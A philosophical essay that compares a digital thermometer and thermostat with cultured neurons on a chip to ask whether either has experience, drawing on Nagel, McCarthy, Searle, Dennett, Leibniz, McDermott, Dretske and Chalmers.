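# Whether a Digital Thermometer or a Dish of Neurons Has Experience

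## The two systems and what is asked about them

Experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, is the felt side of mental life, such as the warmth of a bath, the sting of a cut or the look of red. A system has experience if there is something it is like for that system to be in its current state. Humans have experience, and nearly everyone agrees that dogs do and stones don't. Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about where between dogs and stones experience stops, and they have no agreed test for doubtful cases.

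Most people are sure that a digital thermometer feels nothing. Many are less sure about living neurons in a laboratory dish, although a physicist could describe both as physical parts passing on signals. In 2025, the Australian company Cortical Labs began selling units that keep human brain cells alive on a chip, at $35,000 each (Agarwal, 2025, *Scientists want to build 'living' computers*). We need to know in some detail how the thermometer and the dish work to tell whether a good reason for denying experience to one also applies to the other.

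### The thermometer and the thermostat

The sensing part of a common digital thermometer is a thermistor, a bead of semiconductor whose electrical resistance falls as it warms. A typical one has a resistance of 10,000 ohms (10 kΩ) at 25 °C. A constant β, here 3950 kelvin, describes how steeply the resistance changes, and at any temperature *T* in kelvin

$$R = R_0\, e^{\beta(1/T - 1/T_0)}$$

where $R_0$ is the resistance at the reference temperature $T_0$, 298.15 K. Under a tongue at 37 °C (310.15 K) the exponent comes to about −0.513 and the resistance to about 5,990 Ω.

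The chip measures voltage, not resistance, so the designer puts the thermistor in series with an ordinary 10 kΩ resistor across a 3.3-volt supply. The voltage divides between the two in proportion to their resistances, which leaves about 1.24 V across the thermistor. A 10-bit converter turns that voltage into a whole number between 0 and 1023, here 383. The chip then runs the formula backwards, or looks the number up in a stored table, gets 37.0 and switches on the display segments that form those digits. At 38 °C the count would be 373, so one step of the count corresponds to about a tenth of a degree.

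In the simplest digital thermometer, each reading is independent of the one before it (clinical models often hold the highest value, which requires storing one number), and no part of the device acts on the temperature. If nobody looks at the display, the reading has no further effect.

A thermostat can contain all the same parts, but it uses the count to control a heater. John McCarthy's *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) describes a simple one that turns the heat off a degree above the chosen temperature, turns it on a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. With the thermistor above and a setting of 20 °C, the chip would switch the heater on when the count rises to about 581 and off when it falls to about 557. The heater warms the room, which warms the thermistor and lowers the count. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's output changes the input it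 receives next. The thermostat also has a little memory, because at exactly 20 °C the heater may be on or off, depending on what happened earlier.

### Neurons in a dish

A neuron culture is a population of living nerve cells kept in a dish, usually as a flat layer. Researchers either separate the cells from tissue or grow them from stem cells. For *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected cultures from both sources to the arcade game Pong. Some of their cells came from the cortex of mouse embryos about fifteen days into gestation. Others were human and came from induced pluripotent stem cells, which are mature cells, such as skin cells, that a laboratory has returned to an unspecialised state and can then turn into neurons.

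The cells live for months in a nutrient-rich fluid, alongside the supporting cells they need for long-term survival. They grow branches and form dense connections with one another without anyone planning the wiring.

A neuron fires when charged atoms rush across its membrane and produce a voltage spike lasting about a millisecond. The spike runs along the cell's output fibre and, at junctions called synapses, releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. Single cells in a culture fire without outside stimulation, and after some weeks they begin to fire in bursts, with many cells active together and then quiet again. Kagan and colleagues saw regular synchronized bursts in mouse cultures at day 14. In human cells grown by one method, the bursts did not appear until day 73, while a quicker method gave activity between days 14 and 24. An undisturbed culture stays active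 because its cells excite one another, whereas a thermistor held at a constant temperature gives a steady count, apart from some noise.

Researchers exchange signals with the cells by growing them on a multielectrode array, a chip with many small electrodes in its surface. When a cell fires, the voltage in the fluid around it shifts slightly, and an amplifier connected to the nearest electrode picks up the shift. To stimulate the cells, the chip applies a brief voltage pulse to a chosen electrode, and cells close to it tend to fire. Whoever writes the software decides what a pulse stands for and what counts as a response.

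News coverage often confuses neuron cultures with brain organoids. An organoid is a three-dimensional clump of neural tissue, grown from stem cells, that reproduces some features of one brain region. Agarwal calls the Pong culture a "mini-brain", but it was a flat layer of cells. The arrays of the Swiss company FinalSpark, which the same article describes, do carry organoids, with four organoids per array and eight electrodes per organoid. Many researchers dislike the nickname even for organoids. In Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, Hank Greely, a Stanford specialist in law and the biosciences, says that organoids are too small to be brains and, more importantly, have the wrong architecture. The article compares calling an organoid a brain to calling a broom closet or a stairwell a skyscraper. An assembloid is several organoids joined so that they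 form connections with one another. Annie Kathuria's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University made one about the size of a small blueberry from a brainstem organoid and organoids of other kinds.

These preparations differ less in cell number than their names suggest. A flat culture usually holds between about ten thousand and a million cells. Undark describes month-old organoids as about a millimetre wide, with "millions" of cells. That is probably high for their size, since about one million cells ten micrometres across would fill a ball that wide. Older organoids are larger and do reach the millions, and an assembloid may have several million or a few tens of millions. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, thousands of times more than any of them. The cells in these preparations are also immature, closer to a fetus's than to an adult's.

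### Experience, and two meanings of sentience

The usual definition of experience comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974). On his account, an organism has conscious mental states if there is "something it is like for the organism". The words "for the organism" matter because the experience must belong to the system in question. There is something it is like for a nurse to read a thermometer, but that is a fact about the nurse. Nagel's wording mentions only organisms, but the idea doesn't require one. If it did, the definition alone would rule out the thermometer.

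A brief feeling of warmth would count as experience in this sense, even without thought, memory or self-knowledge. An experience can also exist without anyone else being able to imagine it. Nagel chose bats as his example because hardly anyone doubts that they have experience, although they perceive the world mainly by echolocation, which resembles no human sense. He adds that Martians who could not conceive of human experience would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing precise it is like to be human. Likewise, our inability to imagine being a layer of cortical cells in a dish is not evidence for or against experience in the culture.

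"Sentience" causes more trouble because people use it in two senses. It usually means the capacity to feel, above all to feel pleasure and pain. This is slightly narrower than experience, since a creature that saw colours but found nothing pleasant or unpleasant would have experience but arguably lack sentience. Some neuroscientists use the word in a much thinner sense. Kagan and colleagues, who use it in their paper's title, propose that their cultures meet a formal definition of sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The word "adaptive" excludes a thermometer, which responds to something outside it but doesn't change its own workings as a result. The definition doesn't require feeling, so a culture could meet it without having any experience.

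### Registering, representing, controlling and experiencing

Everyday talk of "sensing" runs together four things that a system may do.

An object registers something if the object's state reliably varies with it. The thermistor registers temperature because its resistance changes with temperature. Mercury in a tube registers temperature by its height, and a puddle does so crudely by freezing. A neuron culture registers electrical pulses, since its firing shifts when they arrive. Registering requires very little, so a great many objects register many different things.

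Representing requires more than registering, because a representation can be wrong. McCarthy's draft *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) gives the example of a child who learns that a candle under the thermostat will make it turn off the furnace. With the candle there, the thermistor is hot and its resistance is correct for that temperature, so it has registered the heat correctly. The reading is mistaken only if it is about the temperature of the room.

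In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argues that little about a simple thermostat makes its internal state about the temperature of the room. The same control mechanism, attached to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train with no change inside. The most one can say of its state is that some A is too F, with A and F left unspecified. Dennett then imagines giving the device an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses and buys its own fuel. Each addition makes it harder to move the device to another job without reorganising it, until its states fit heat in this room and practically nothing else. Representation comes in degrees on this view, and the simple thermostat has about as little as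 a thing can have.

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, takes the stricter view that the information in such devices exists only for the people who build and read them. On either view, the count of 383 means 37.0 °C because an engineer set up the conversion. The same doubt applies to the dish. Pulses that stand for the position of a ball in one experiment could stand for the water level of a tank in the next, and if the cells register anything about balls in particular, they do so through a handful of electrodes. An adaptive culture may still have a stronger claim than a thermostat to represent something, because its own organisation changes with what happens to it.

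To control something is to act on it to bring it to a certain state or keep it there. A thermostat controls the temperature of a room, while a thermometer only measures it. A culture on its own controls nothing outside the dish, but it can when it is connected to a game of Pong in a closed loop, with its firing moving the paddle. Whether a culture controls anything outside the dish therefore depends largely on the equipment around the cells. Anyone who holds that control is sufficient for experience has to accept that connecting a culture to such equipment could give it experience.

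Registering, controlling and representing do not by definition include experience. A person in dreamless sleep still regulates blood pressure and body temperature but, as far as anyone can tell, has no experience. A person in a vivid dream experiences a great deal while registering little of the outside world and controlling almost none of it. Few people think a thermostat does more than register and control temperature, and perhaps faintly represent it, though the philosopher David Chalmers has taken seriously the idea that it also has experience.

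### Whether a thermostat has beliefs

Around 1980 McCarthy, Searle and Dennett argued over whether a thermostat believes anything. The argument was mostly not about whether thermostats have an inner life.

McCarthy gives the simple thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. It has no opinion about the weather or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. He admits that he maintains this partly to provoke people who think such talk sloppy, but he also has a serious principle: a mental word is legitimate for a machine when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. A good ascription of beliefs should be reasonably consistent, trace the beliefs to observation, and make the behaviour sensible given the goal. It should also be economical, so a stone that never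 does anything gets no beliefs.

McCarthy concedes that for a single thermostat the gain is modest. The case improves when one considers all possible thermostats, since the three beliefs stay the same while the mechanisms for measuring temperature vary. Belief talk also helps with faults. When the upstairs of his own house overheated, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was. (Neither did. A valve had stuck.)

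Searle rejects this view. He holds that the study of mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this is false. He says he is asserting this without argument, but he does describe what a "hunk of metal on the wall" would need in order to have beliefs. A real belief has content and conditions under which it is true, and it can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious. He adds that if thermostats had beliefs, the mind would be everywhere, and a science of the mind could no longer distinguish minds from livers.

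That last charge is mistaken. In his draft, McCarthy replies that he never ascribed beliefs to all machinery, only to systems for which talking about beliefs best expresses what somebody knows about them. He compares including thermostats to including 0 and 1 among the numbers. Nobody needs a number system to count one thing, but a system without 0 and 1 would be awkward. This reply doesn't answer Searle's main assertion, because Searle doesn't accept that a description's usefulness to an observer shows that a system really has beliefs.

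Dennett tries to get past the standoff by asking when attributing beliefs to a thing successfully predicts its behavior. One can predict what a thing will do from its physics (the physical stance), from what its maker built it to do (the design stance), or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires (the intentional stance). Dennett counts as a believer anything whose behavior can be predicted reliably and extensively from the intentional stance. This includes the thermostat, as a degenerate case. He excludes a lectern because, although one could predict that it will stay where it is by saying it wants to, everybody already knew it would do nothing.

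*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single physiological mechanism covers them all, so "it wants food" describes a pattern we would miss by looking only at physiology. A simple thermostat does poorly by this condition because one mechanism explains everything it does. McCarthy's point about the variety of thermostats is only limited help, because it finds unity across many devices rather than in the behavior of any one of them.

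Deciding whether the thermostat has beliefs would not settle whether it has experience. If McCarthy is right, it has beliefs in the sense that its states satisfy conditions about consistency, observation and action, which do not include feeling. Nagel had already made the general point that one could ascribe functional or intentional states, including beliefs, to automata that behaved like people but experienced nothing. If Searle is right, the thermostat has no states with propositional content. That does not rule out experience, because a flash of warmth has no propositional content either, and a creature might feel warm or sore without believing anything.

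Either of two further premises would connect belief to experience. The first is that only a conscious being can have real beliefs. Proof of real belief would then be proof of experience, but meeting McCarthy's criteria would not be proof of real belief. The second is that being conscious just is having beliefs of the right kind, so enough of the right beliefs would make a system conscious. McCarthy leans this way when he explains awareness as belief in certain sentences, and self-awareness as belief in sentences about the self. But his thermostat has no beliefs about itself, so it is not self-aware even by his own account, and his definition of awareness does not cover whether its awareness of the room's temperature involves any feeling.

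Kagan and colleagues have since applied the language of belief to neurons in a dish. They write that under the free energy principle, neuronal networks hold "beliefs" (their quotation marks) about the state of the world. According to this theory, self-organising systems act to reduce the mismatch between what their internal model predicts and the input they receive. Such a belief is an internal state that changes with input and helps to explain what the culture does next, which is close to what McCarthy meant. Searle's objection is harder to apply to the culture than to a thermostat, because he attributed the human capacity for real belief to the brain's biological make-up, some of which the culture shares and none of which is found in a thermostat.

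## The argument that a thermometer has no experience, and its extension to neurons

An obvious reason for denying experience to a digital thermometer is that we know everything that happens inside it. The thermistor warms, its resistance falls, the chip turns a voltage into a count, and the display shows 37.0. Nowhere along the way does anything feel warm. If that is a good reason, it seems to apply to neurons in a dish as well:

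1. A digital thermometer has no experience.
2. It has none because physical steps fully describe its working, and none of those steps involves feeling.
3. Physical steps also fully describe the working of a neuron culture, and none of those involves feeling either.
4. So a neuron culture has no experience.

The argument extends from thermometers to neuron cultures only if premise 2 is a general rule. The rule is that a thing has no experience if physical steps fully describe how it works and feeling is not one of those steps.

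Premise 3 is true at most in principle, because nobody can write out the steps for a culture as an engineer can for a thermometer. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet according to *What It's Like to Be a Worm*, the OpenWorm project to emulate its nervous system in a computer is unfinished after fifteen years, and processes inside the cells may be part of the difficulty. A small culture has more than thirty times as many cells. Still, the missing steps are presumably more chemistry, so the premise is reasonable, and the problem with the argument is its rule.

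### The same argument applied to brains

Leibniz gave the classic version of this idea in the *Monadology*, which he began in 1714. He imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts acting on one another, and nothing that explains a perception.

Leibniz made the same point about brains as about mills. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, discusses a 1702 letter in which Leibniz writes that even eyes sharp enough to see the smallest parts of bodies would bring us no closer to the origin of perception. Leibniz adds that the visible thing most like a thought is an image in a mirror, and that traces in a brain could be no more accurate than such an image, yet a mirror perceives nothing.

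The computer scientist Drew McDermott makes a similar point about real nervous systems in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*. He writes that the mapped circuits of a leech strike us much as a computer does. We can follow their workings and model them as computation, and "we can see the absence of experience". He adds that what we understand of human and other mammalian brains doesn't look different in kind.

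McDermott gives his leech a few dozen neurons, but a medicinal leech has about 400 in each of the 21 clusters along its body, or more than 8,000, which is close to the number of cells in a small culture. He also says that we can model such circuits "perfectly well", but the worm project casts doubt on that. Neither correction helps the argument about the thermometer, because the impression of emptiness doesn't depend on the number of cells. Researchers now have a fruit fly's wiring diagram, as the Preposterous Universe podcast reports, but nobody has identified a feeling in it. They are nowhere near having a human one, and according to *The Brain* (1998), an issue of the journal *Daedalus*, some researchers doubt that even a complete map of brain activity would account for subjective experience. They compare treating such a map as an explanation to mapping a city's communication networks,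 matching the traffic to social events, and then claiming to have explained the material basis of culture.

So the rule that excludes experience in the culture also excludes it in every human brain. Most people will conclude that the rule is false, since each of them knows that they have experience.

Leibniz concluded instead that perception must belong to something without parts, and so not to a brain or any other machine. But it would be odd to cite him in arguing that a thermometer has no experience. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz*, he was a panpsychist who placed mind-like substances everywhere, even in inanimate objects. In his view, most of these substances perceive without being aware of anything, so their perceptions are not experiences in the sense used here.

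Leibniz found nothing in the mill that explains perception and concluded that the mill has no perception. On Duncan's reading, he assumed that whatever arises naturally from matter must be intelligible, at least to some creature, as arising from it. Leibniz thought no creature could understand perception as arising from shapes and motions, so he concluded that it doesn't. He used the same reasoning against Newton, arguing that matter has no natural power to attract because nobody could conceive of a mechanical explanation of gravitational attraction. He was wrong about gravity. Duncan cautions that allowing matter non-mechanical forces may do nothing to explain minds, but the mistake does suggest that people are poor judges of what is beyond explanation.

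The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy prefers a different reading, based on unity. Each part of a mirror reflects a part of your body, but nothing in the mirror represents the whole of you, whereas another person's perception of you is a unified whole. Any material representation is spread over parts, as the mirror's is. Even the thermometer's count of 383 is spread over ten separate bits. On this reading too, the argument applies to the brain as much as to the thermometer.

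There is also reason to expect that the visitor wouldn't find experience in the mill even if it were there. In *Experience as Representation*, Dretske distinguishes a representation from what it represents. When someone sees an orange pumpkin, the electrical and chemical event in their grey brain tissue isn't orange. A person looking into the head sees that event but not the pumpkin as it appears, much as someone who can't read Chinese can see the characters in a book without learning the story. Dretske admits that this raises another hard question, which is how events in tissue come to represent pumpkins at all. But if he is even roughly right, looking for feeling inside a system is a poor way to test whether the system feels.

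### Other reasons for denying experience to a thermometer

Someone who gives up the rule may still have good reasons for being sure that a thermometer has no experience. There are at least five possible reasons, and they apply differently to a thermostat with memory and to a culture of neurons.

One reason to deny that a thermometer has experience is that it makes no use of its own reading. This reason doesn't apply to a thermostat, whose reading switches a heater on and off, or to a culture of neurons, where the firing of one cell changes the firing of others. If using the reading were all that the thermometer lacked, connecting it to a heater would give it a feeling of warmth, or at least remove our reason for denying it one.

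McDermott offers a more demanding idea of use. Suppose a robot sees a stick bend as it enters water, feels the stick, and concludes that it was straight all along. To report that the stick *appeared* bent, the robot must treat the output of its visual system as a fact about that system, not only as a fact about the stick. A thermostat usually treats its count only as information about the room, but a simple device can have a minimal form of this ability. In the circuit described earlier, the count goes to 1023 if the wire to the thermistor breaks. A thermostat that then displays an error message is using the count as information about its own sensor. Nothing about the firing of a culture suggests that it does the same, so the thermostat meets this condition better than the culture does. The condition may also exclude too much. McDermott thinks that archer fish, which shoot insects down with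 drops of water, correct for the bending of light without noticing any distortion, and he guesses that fish are not conscious. Someone who thinks that a hooked fish feels pain has reason to reject the condition.

Another reason for denying that a thermometer has experience is that it keeps no history that matters to it. Leibniz reserved the word "soul" for things whose perceptions are more distinct and come with memory, such as a dog that runs away from a stick because it remembers being hurt by one. If "matters to it" means only "affects what it does next", the reason doesn't apply to a thermostat with memory, or to a culture of neurons, where activity can strengthen or weaken the connections between cells. If it means that the history is important from the system's own point of view, the reason already assumes an answer to the question about experience. A lack of memory is also weak evidence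 against experience, because a person who forgets each moment as it passes could still be in pain.

A more promising reason is that nothing is good or bad for a thermometer. A temperature of 42 °C is dangerous for the patient, but displaying it neither helps nor harms the device. Nothing is good or bad for a thermostat either, because the target it works to reach belongs to the people in the room. Searle argues more generally that we readily attribute mental states to our tools because they are extensions of our own purposes.

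McDermott describes what more a machine would need, using the example of a robot searching a burning house for a baby. The robot has the goals of staying undamaged and finding anyone inside, and it has to weigh them against each other as the heat rises. If you ask why it takes one corridor and not another, it can answer that there is less fire there. But reasons have to stop somewhere, so it can't give a further reason for not wanting to be destroyed, and it classifies extreme heat as something to avoid in itself, not because of some further consequence. McDermott says that the robot then has "something like a quale of unpleasantness", a quale being the felt quality of an experience. He words this cautiously and accepts that pleasantness is at most one dimension of an experience. A thermostat lacks even this and is more like the pool pump he mentions elsewhere, which keeps the water moving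 without preferring anything.

So the reason applies to the thermostat. It is harder to say whether it applies to the culture, because the cells die if their fluid runs out of nutrients, and that is bad for them in the way that drought is bad for a plant. Whether this kind of harm has anything to do with experience depends on whether being alive is what separates things that have experience from things that don't. The reason also applies most directly to pleasure and pain, so it counts against sentience in the usual sense more than against experience of every kind.

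What a system's states do must matter more than how many it has, though some people will say that a thermometer has too few states to have experience. Its converter can produce 1,024 different counts, and a thermostat that also stores whether the heater is on has about twice as many states. This would separate both devices from a culture of 10,000 cells. If each cell is either firing or silent in a given millisecond, the culture has 2^10,000 possible patterns, about 10^3,010, although far fewer occur in practice because the cells tend to fire together. But a one-kilobyte memory chip has 8,192 bits and so about 10^2,466 possible states, and nobody thinks that soldering one into a thermometer would bring it closer to feeling warm. A small number of states might also mean a very simple experience rather than none.

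The last reason is that we don't need experience to explain anything we observe in a thermometer. The circuit accounts for every digit on the display. Searle reasons the same way about a robot that behaves just like a person. He says we would attribute a mind to it until we learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour, and then we would stop. He is talking about mental states that are about things, such as beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* cautions that his 1980 argument doesn't directly support conclusions about consciousness. But the same reasoning can be applied easily enough to experience.

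Searle says we attribute minds to apes and dogs for roughly two reasons: we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise, and we can see that they are made of similar stuff to ourselves. Neither reason applies to a thermostat, whose behaviour, like a thermometer's, can be explained without experience. The first reason applies only weakly to a culture of neurons, because its bursts of firing make sense as cells exciting one another. The second applies much better, at least at the level of single cells, and human cultures are made of human cells.

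However, a scientist studying a human brain from outside might one day explain every movement of its owner's mouth by the firing of neurons, including the movements that produce the words "I am in pain". We would then not need to assume that the person has experience to explain what we observe, either. This limits what the reason can support, but doesn't make it worthless.

### No reason to believe, and reason to disbelieve

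"There is no reason to think that a thermometer has experience" is a weaker claim than "there is reason to think that it has none". People slide from one to the other easily, and sometimes they are entitled to. Whether they are depends on whether experience, if it were present, would have left a sign. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Writing *E* for the claim that a system has experience (or a particular experience, such as pain),

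$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{no sign})}{P(\text{not } E \mid \text{no sign})} = \frac{P(E)}{P(\text{not } E)} \times \frac{P(\text{no sign} \mid E)}{P(\text{no sign} \mid \text{not } E)}$$

Suppose that a dog with a painful leg limps nine times in ten and a dog without pain limps one time in a hundred. The probability of seeing no limp is then 0.1 if the dog is in pain and 0.99 if it is not. Seeing no limp therefore multiplies the odds that the dog is in pain by 0.1/0.99, or about a tenth, so the absence of a limp is good evidence that the dog is not in pain.

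A thermometer does nothing comparable to limping. Its circuit fixes what the display shows, so we would expect to see the same digits whether or not the device felt anything. Both probabilities in the last fraction are therefore 1, and the odds don't change. Someone who believes that experience always changes what a system does will disagree, and can count the fact that the thermometer does just what its circuit diagram predicts as evidence that it has no experience. Cultures of neurons provide little more evidence. A layer of cells can't limp or complain, and its electrical activity would be evidence only if we knew which activity goes with experience.

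The thermometer case therefore supports only the weaker claim, whether it is argued from the mechanism or from the lack of signs. Most of our confidence that a thermometer has no experience comes from the low odds we already gave to experience in small electrical devices. Those odds may be reasonable, but we didn't learn them by looking inside such a device, and Chalmers has asked what reason there is for them.

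The human body keeps registering and controlling its own temperature during dreamless sleep. If there is no experience then, registering and controlling temperature are not enough for experience, which is some reason to think that a thermometer and a thermostat have none. The same evidence bears on the cultured neurons, because living neurons in a sleeping cortex keep firing and exciting one another. So living, connected, active neurons are apparently not enough either. This is the best positive evidence so far against experience in either system, but it is not conclusive, because a sleeper who reports nothing on waking may have had experiences and forgotten them. Leibniz similarly argues that remembering nothing from a faint doesn't show that we perceived nothing during it, though his notion of perception is broader than experience.

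Even when the evidence is equally thin for both, someone can give a neuron culture higher starting odds of having experience than a thermometer without being inconsistent. Every undisputed case of experience involves neurons, and a thermometer has none.

### Three ways out

Anyone who found the original argument convincing has to give something up, and the easiest thing to give up is the inference that something feels nothing because we can see how it works. They can still believe that the thermometer feels nothing, because of low starting odds and the evidence from sleep, while admitting that a full description of a culture's workings would not by itself show that the culture feels nothing. John Locke was similarly cautious about matter in general. Duncan reports that Locke thought we cannot discover by contemplating our own ideas whether God has given some suitably arranged matter the power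 to think. Someone who takes this position loses what seemed the most obvious reason to deny that the thermometer has experience, and has to leave open whether the culture has any.

Another option, illusionism, is to keep the inference and accept that brains have no experience either. Illusionists agree that people see colours, get hurt and want the pain to stop, but they deny that these states have the private felt quality that introspection seems to reveal. They then have to explain why the states seem to have it.

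McDermott uses free will to show how such an explanation might work. A robot stands next to a bomb with a lit fuse and uses a model of the world to predict what will happen. The model can't contain a complete copy of the robot, since the copy would have to contain the model, and so on. The robot therefore has to treat its own next move as open while treating everything else as caused. It will mistakenly believe that its decisions are undetermined. Once we know why it believes this, we no longer have to explain how the belief could be true.

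McDermott hopes to treat experience in a similar way. He warns that the result will sound like "explaining away", as he thinks almost any materialist account will, including the correct one. He isn't quite an illusionist, because he ultimately identifies consciousness with something computational rather than denying it. *Killing the Observer* takes a related view. It holds that felt qualities seem private because our basic sensory representations are not themselves represented, and that consciousness, apart from this appearance, is an integrated representation of the organism in the world that the organism uses to control its behaviour.

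Critics reply that seeming to be in pain is already a painful experience, so the experience can't be an illusion. Illusionists answer that the seeming is a representation or a judgment, which a mechanism can produce. I don't think either side's argument should persuade the other. But illusionism still distinguishes brains from thermometers, because a human brain represents itself as having felt states and a thermometer represents nothing about itself. A flat layer of immature cells seems unlikely to represent itself as having felt states.

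The remaining option is to name a difference between brains and thermometers that explains why only brains have experience, and then check whether cultures have it. Searle proposes causal power. He agrees that we are machines, but says that our biological structure gives us our mental capacities. Whether a different chemistry could do the same is, for him, an empirical question, like whether anything without chlorophyll can photosynthesise. This doesn't settle whether cultures have experience, because he doesn't say which powers matter or whether a few thousand disconnected cortical cells would keep them.

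Dretske proposes that a thermometer differs from an experience in the source of its representation. A thermometer represents temperature because people built it and use it for that purpose, while experiences, he thinks, represent things naturally, without anybody assigning them a meaning. The pulses that reach a culture on an electrode array get their meaning from whoever wrote the software, which puts the culture closer to the thermometer. But neurons also have evolved functions, and it isn't obvious whether they keep them in a dish. Such history matters in Dretske's theory, so two biologically identical organisms with different pasts could have different experiences, which he concedes many philosophers find hard to accept. By the same reasoning, a patch of cultured cells could match a patch of living cortex in every physical detail and still differ from it in what, if anything, it contributes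 to experience.

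## The case that even a thermostat has experience

Chalmers asks what justifies starting from the assumption that small electrical devices are very unlikely to have experience, briefly in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* and at length in *The Conscious Mind* (1996). His example is a thermostat, which does about as little processing as a device can while still acting on a reading.

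### The creature that feels only hot and cold

The philosopher Dan Lloyd hoped to understand consciousness by studying a very simple model of it, and he chose NETtalk, an artificial neural network that turns written English into speech sounds. Chalmers replies that a thermostat would serve as well, since both take an input, transform it in a simple way and produce an output. Lloyd wants the model to pick up distinctions that also matter in our world, and a thermostat picks up the difference between hot and cold. Lloyd also stresses that a network stores several pieces of information across the same units. A thermostat doesn't do this, but Chalmers doubts that the simplest experiences need it. He imagines a traumatised creature that can no longer distinguish anything except hot and cold, and says that it would still have experience.

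Chalmers is partly teasing. Lloyd concedes that NETtalk only models experience and doesn't have it. Chalmers finds this harder to believe than the claim that NETtalk has experience, because a model should explain something, and nothing in the network explains why there is experience at all.

But he also makes the serious point that it is hard to name a requirement for experience that is plausible and that a thermostat doesn't meet. Requiring a system to be able to report its experiences is too strict, because that excludes dogs and cats. Requiring it to be able to think about them is probably too strict as well. Some people suggest complexity. Life needs complexity for adaptation and reproduction, but anyone who says that experience needs it should be able to say what for. In a case like colour vision, it seems essential to him that the system tells things apart and uses the result to control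 what it does, which a thermostat also does.

The imagined creature shows that an experience can have a structure with only two positions, but not that everything with such a structure has experience. We grant the creature experience because it used to be an ordinary feeling animal and has presumably kept whatever made it able to feel. Two things can share a structure without sharing their other properties, as a railway and its map do. Chalmers doesn't claim otherwise. He says that models like Lloyd's take experience for granted and at best match its structure, so he needs another principle to get from the structure to the experience.

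### Information with two aspects

The principle David Chalmers proposes in *The Conscious Mind* concerns information, in a sense he adapts from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Information in this sense is a state selected from a range of possible states, and it needn't be about anything. Two states of a physical object count as different information states only if they have different effects on something further along a causal chain. A light switch can rest at many angles, but the lamp responds only to whether the switch is up or down, so the switch has two information states with respect to the lamp.

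Chalmers gives his thermostat three information states, which lead to heating, cooling and no action. The digital thermostat described earlier also has three, because it turns the heater on, turns it off or leaves it alone. Counts of 600 and 700 are the same state because both turn the heater on.

Experiences also have positions in a space. Colours vary along three dimensions, and because people can match and report them accordingly, Chalmers infers that something in the visual cortex varies in the same three ways. He suggests as a basic law that information has two aspects, one physical and one experienced. Someone's brain physically realises an information state with the same structure as their experience whenever they have one. The law is weaker in the other direction, where an experience accompanies every occurrence of a physical state for at least some kinds of physical information.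 The thermostat is certain to have experience only if this holds for all kinds.

Chalmers supports the law mainly by pointing to the way people talk about experience. The processes that produce speech receive only a colour's position in colour space, not the wavelengths of light or the firing of particular neurons, so a person asked how red differs from green can say only that they are just different. Chalmers thinks this could explain why we judge colours to have indescribable qualities, and that whatever explains the judgments probably underlies the experiences too. This is a reason to link information with experience in systems that make such judgments, but a thermostat makes none, so the claim that it has experience needs a separate argument.

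### Going down the scale

Chalmers starts with humans and works down to simpler systems. He sees little reason to doubt that dogs and mice have experience. A mouse can tell many things apart by sight, and it probably has a correspondingly detailed visual experience. Lizards, fish and slugs perceive less, so they probably experience less. It would be odd for experience to stop while perception was still fairly complex, because either detailed experience would suddenly disappear or some animals would have rich perception and hardly any experience. He finds it more natural for experience and perception to get simpler together. The simplest experience would then belong to something with the simplest perception, such as a thermostat.

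He describes this experience as an unarticulated "flash", with no thought or concepts. He compares the thermostat's three states to seeing only black, white or grey, but says that even this comparison attributes far too much structure to them.

Two further considerations support the conclusion. First, if a system of *n* elements has no experience and a system of *n* + 1 has some, any particular value of *n* looks arbitrary. Second, Chalmers believes that experience is a fundamental property, which physics doesn't explain. Other fundamental properties are found everywhere, even in simple things, so he would expect experience to be too. The second consideration will persuade only people who already share his view of experience.

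He writes that anyone who finds the conclusion crazy "at least owes us an account of just why it is crazy". The reason would presumably be that the thermostat lacks something experience obviously requires, but he can't find any such thing.

Chalmers warns that the ideas in the chapter are the most likely in the book to be entirely wrong, and he thinks the key to a fundamental theory probably lies elsewhere. A better version of the law might exclude thermostats, though his intuition is that they might still have experience. Or they might have only "protophenomenal" properties, which are ingredients of experience but not experiences. The philosopher Catherine Wilson reports that Chalmers has more recently preferred idealism to panpsychism; idealism holds that reality is fundamentally mental (Wilson (2018), in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon*).

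He is right that there is no obvious place for experience to stop, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't stop. Suppose that someone who had never heard of nuclear fission assembled a ball of uranium-235 a little at a time. They would see no reason for one weight to matter more than another, yet at roughly 50 kilograms the ball would begin to sustain a chain reaction. A threshold can look arbitrary until a theory explains it, and there is no agreed theory of experience.

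Chalmers's series of ever simpler systems is also less gradual than it sounds. It ranks systems by how many distinctions they perceive, and by that measure a thermostat is only a little below a slug. But unlike the slug, the thermostat has no living cells and no animal body. Chalmers can reply that neither is obviously necessary for experience. That may be true, but then his argument rests on his challenge to name the missing ingredient, and the series adds little to it.

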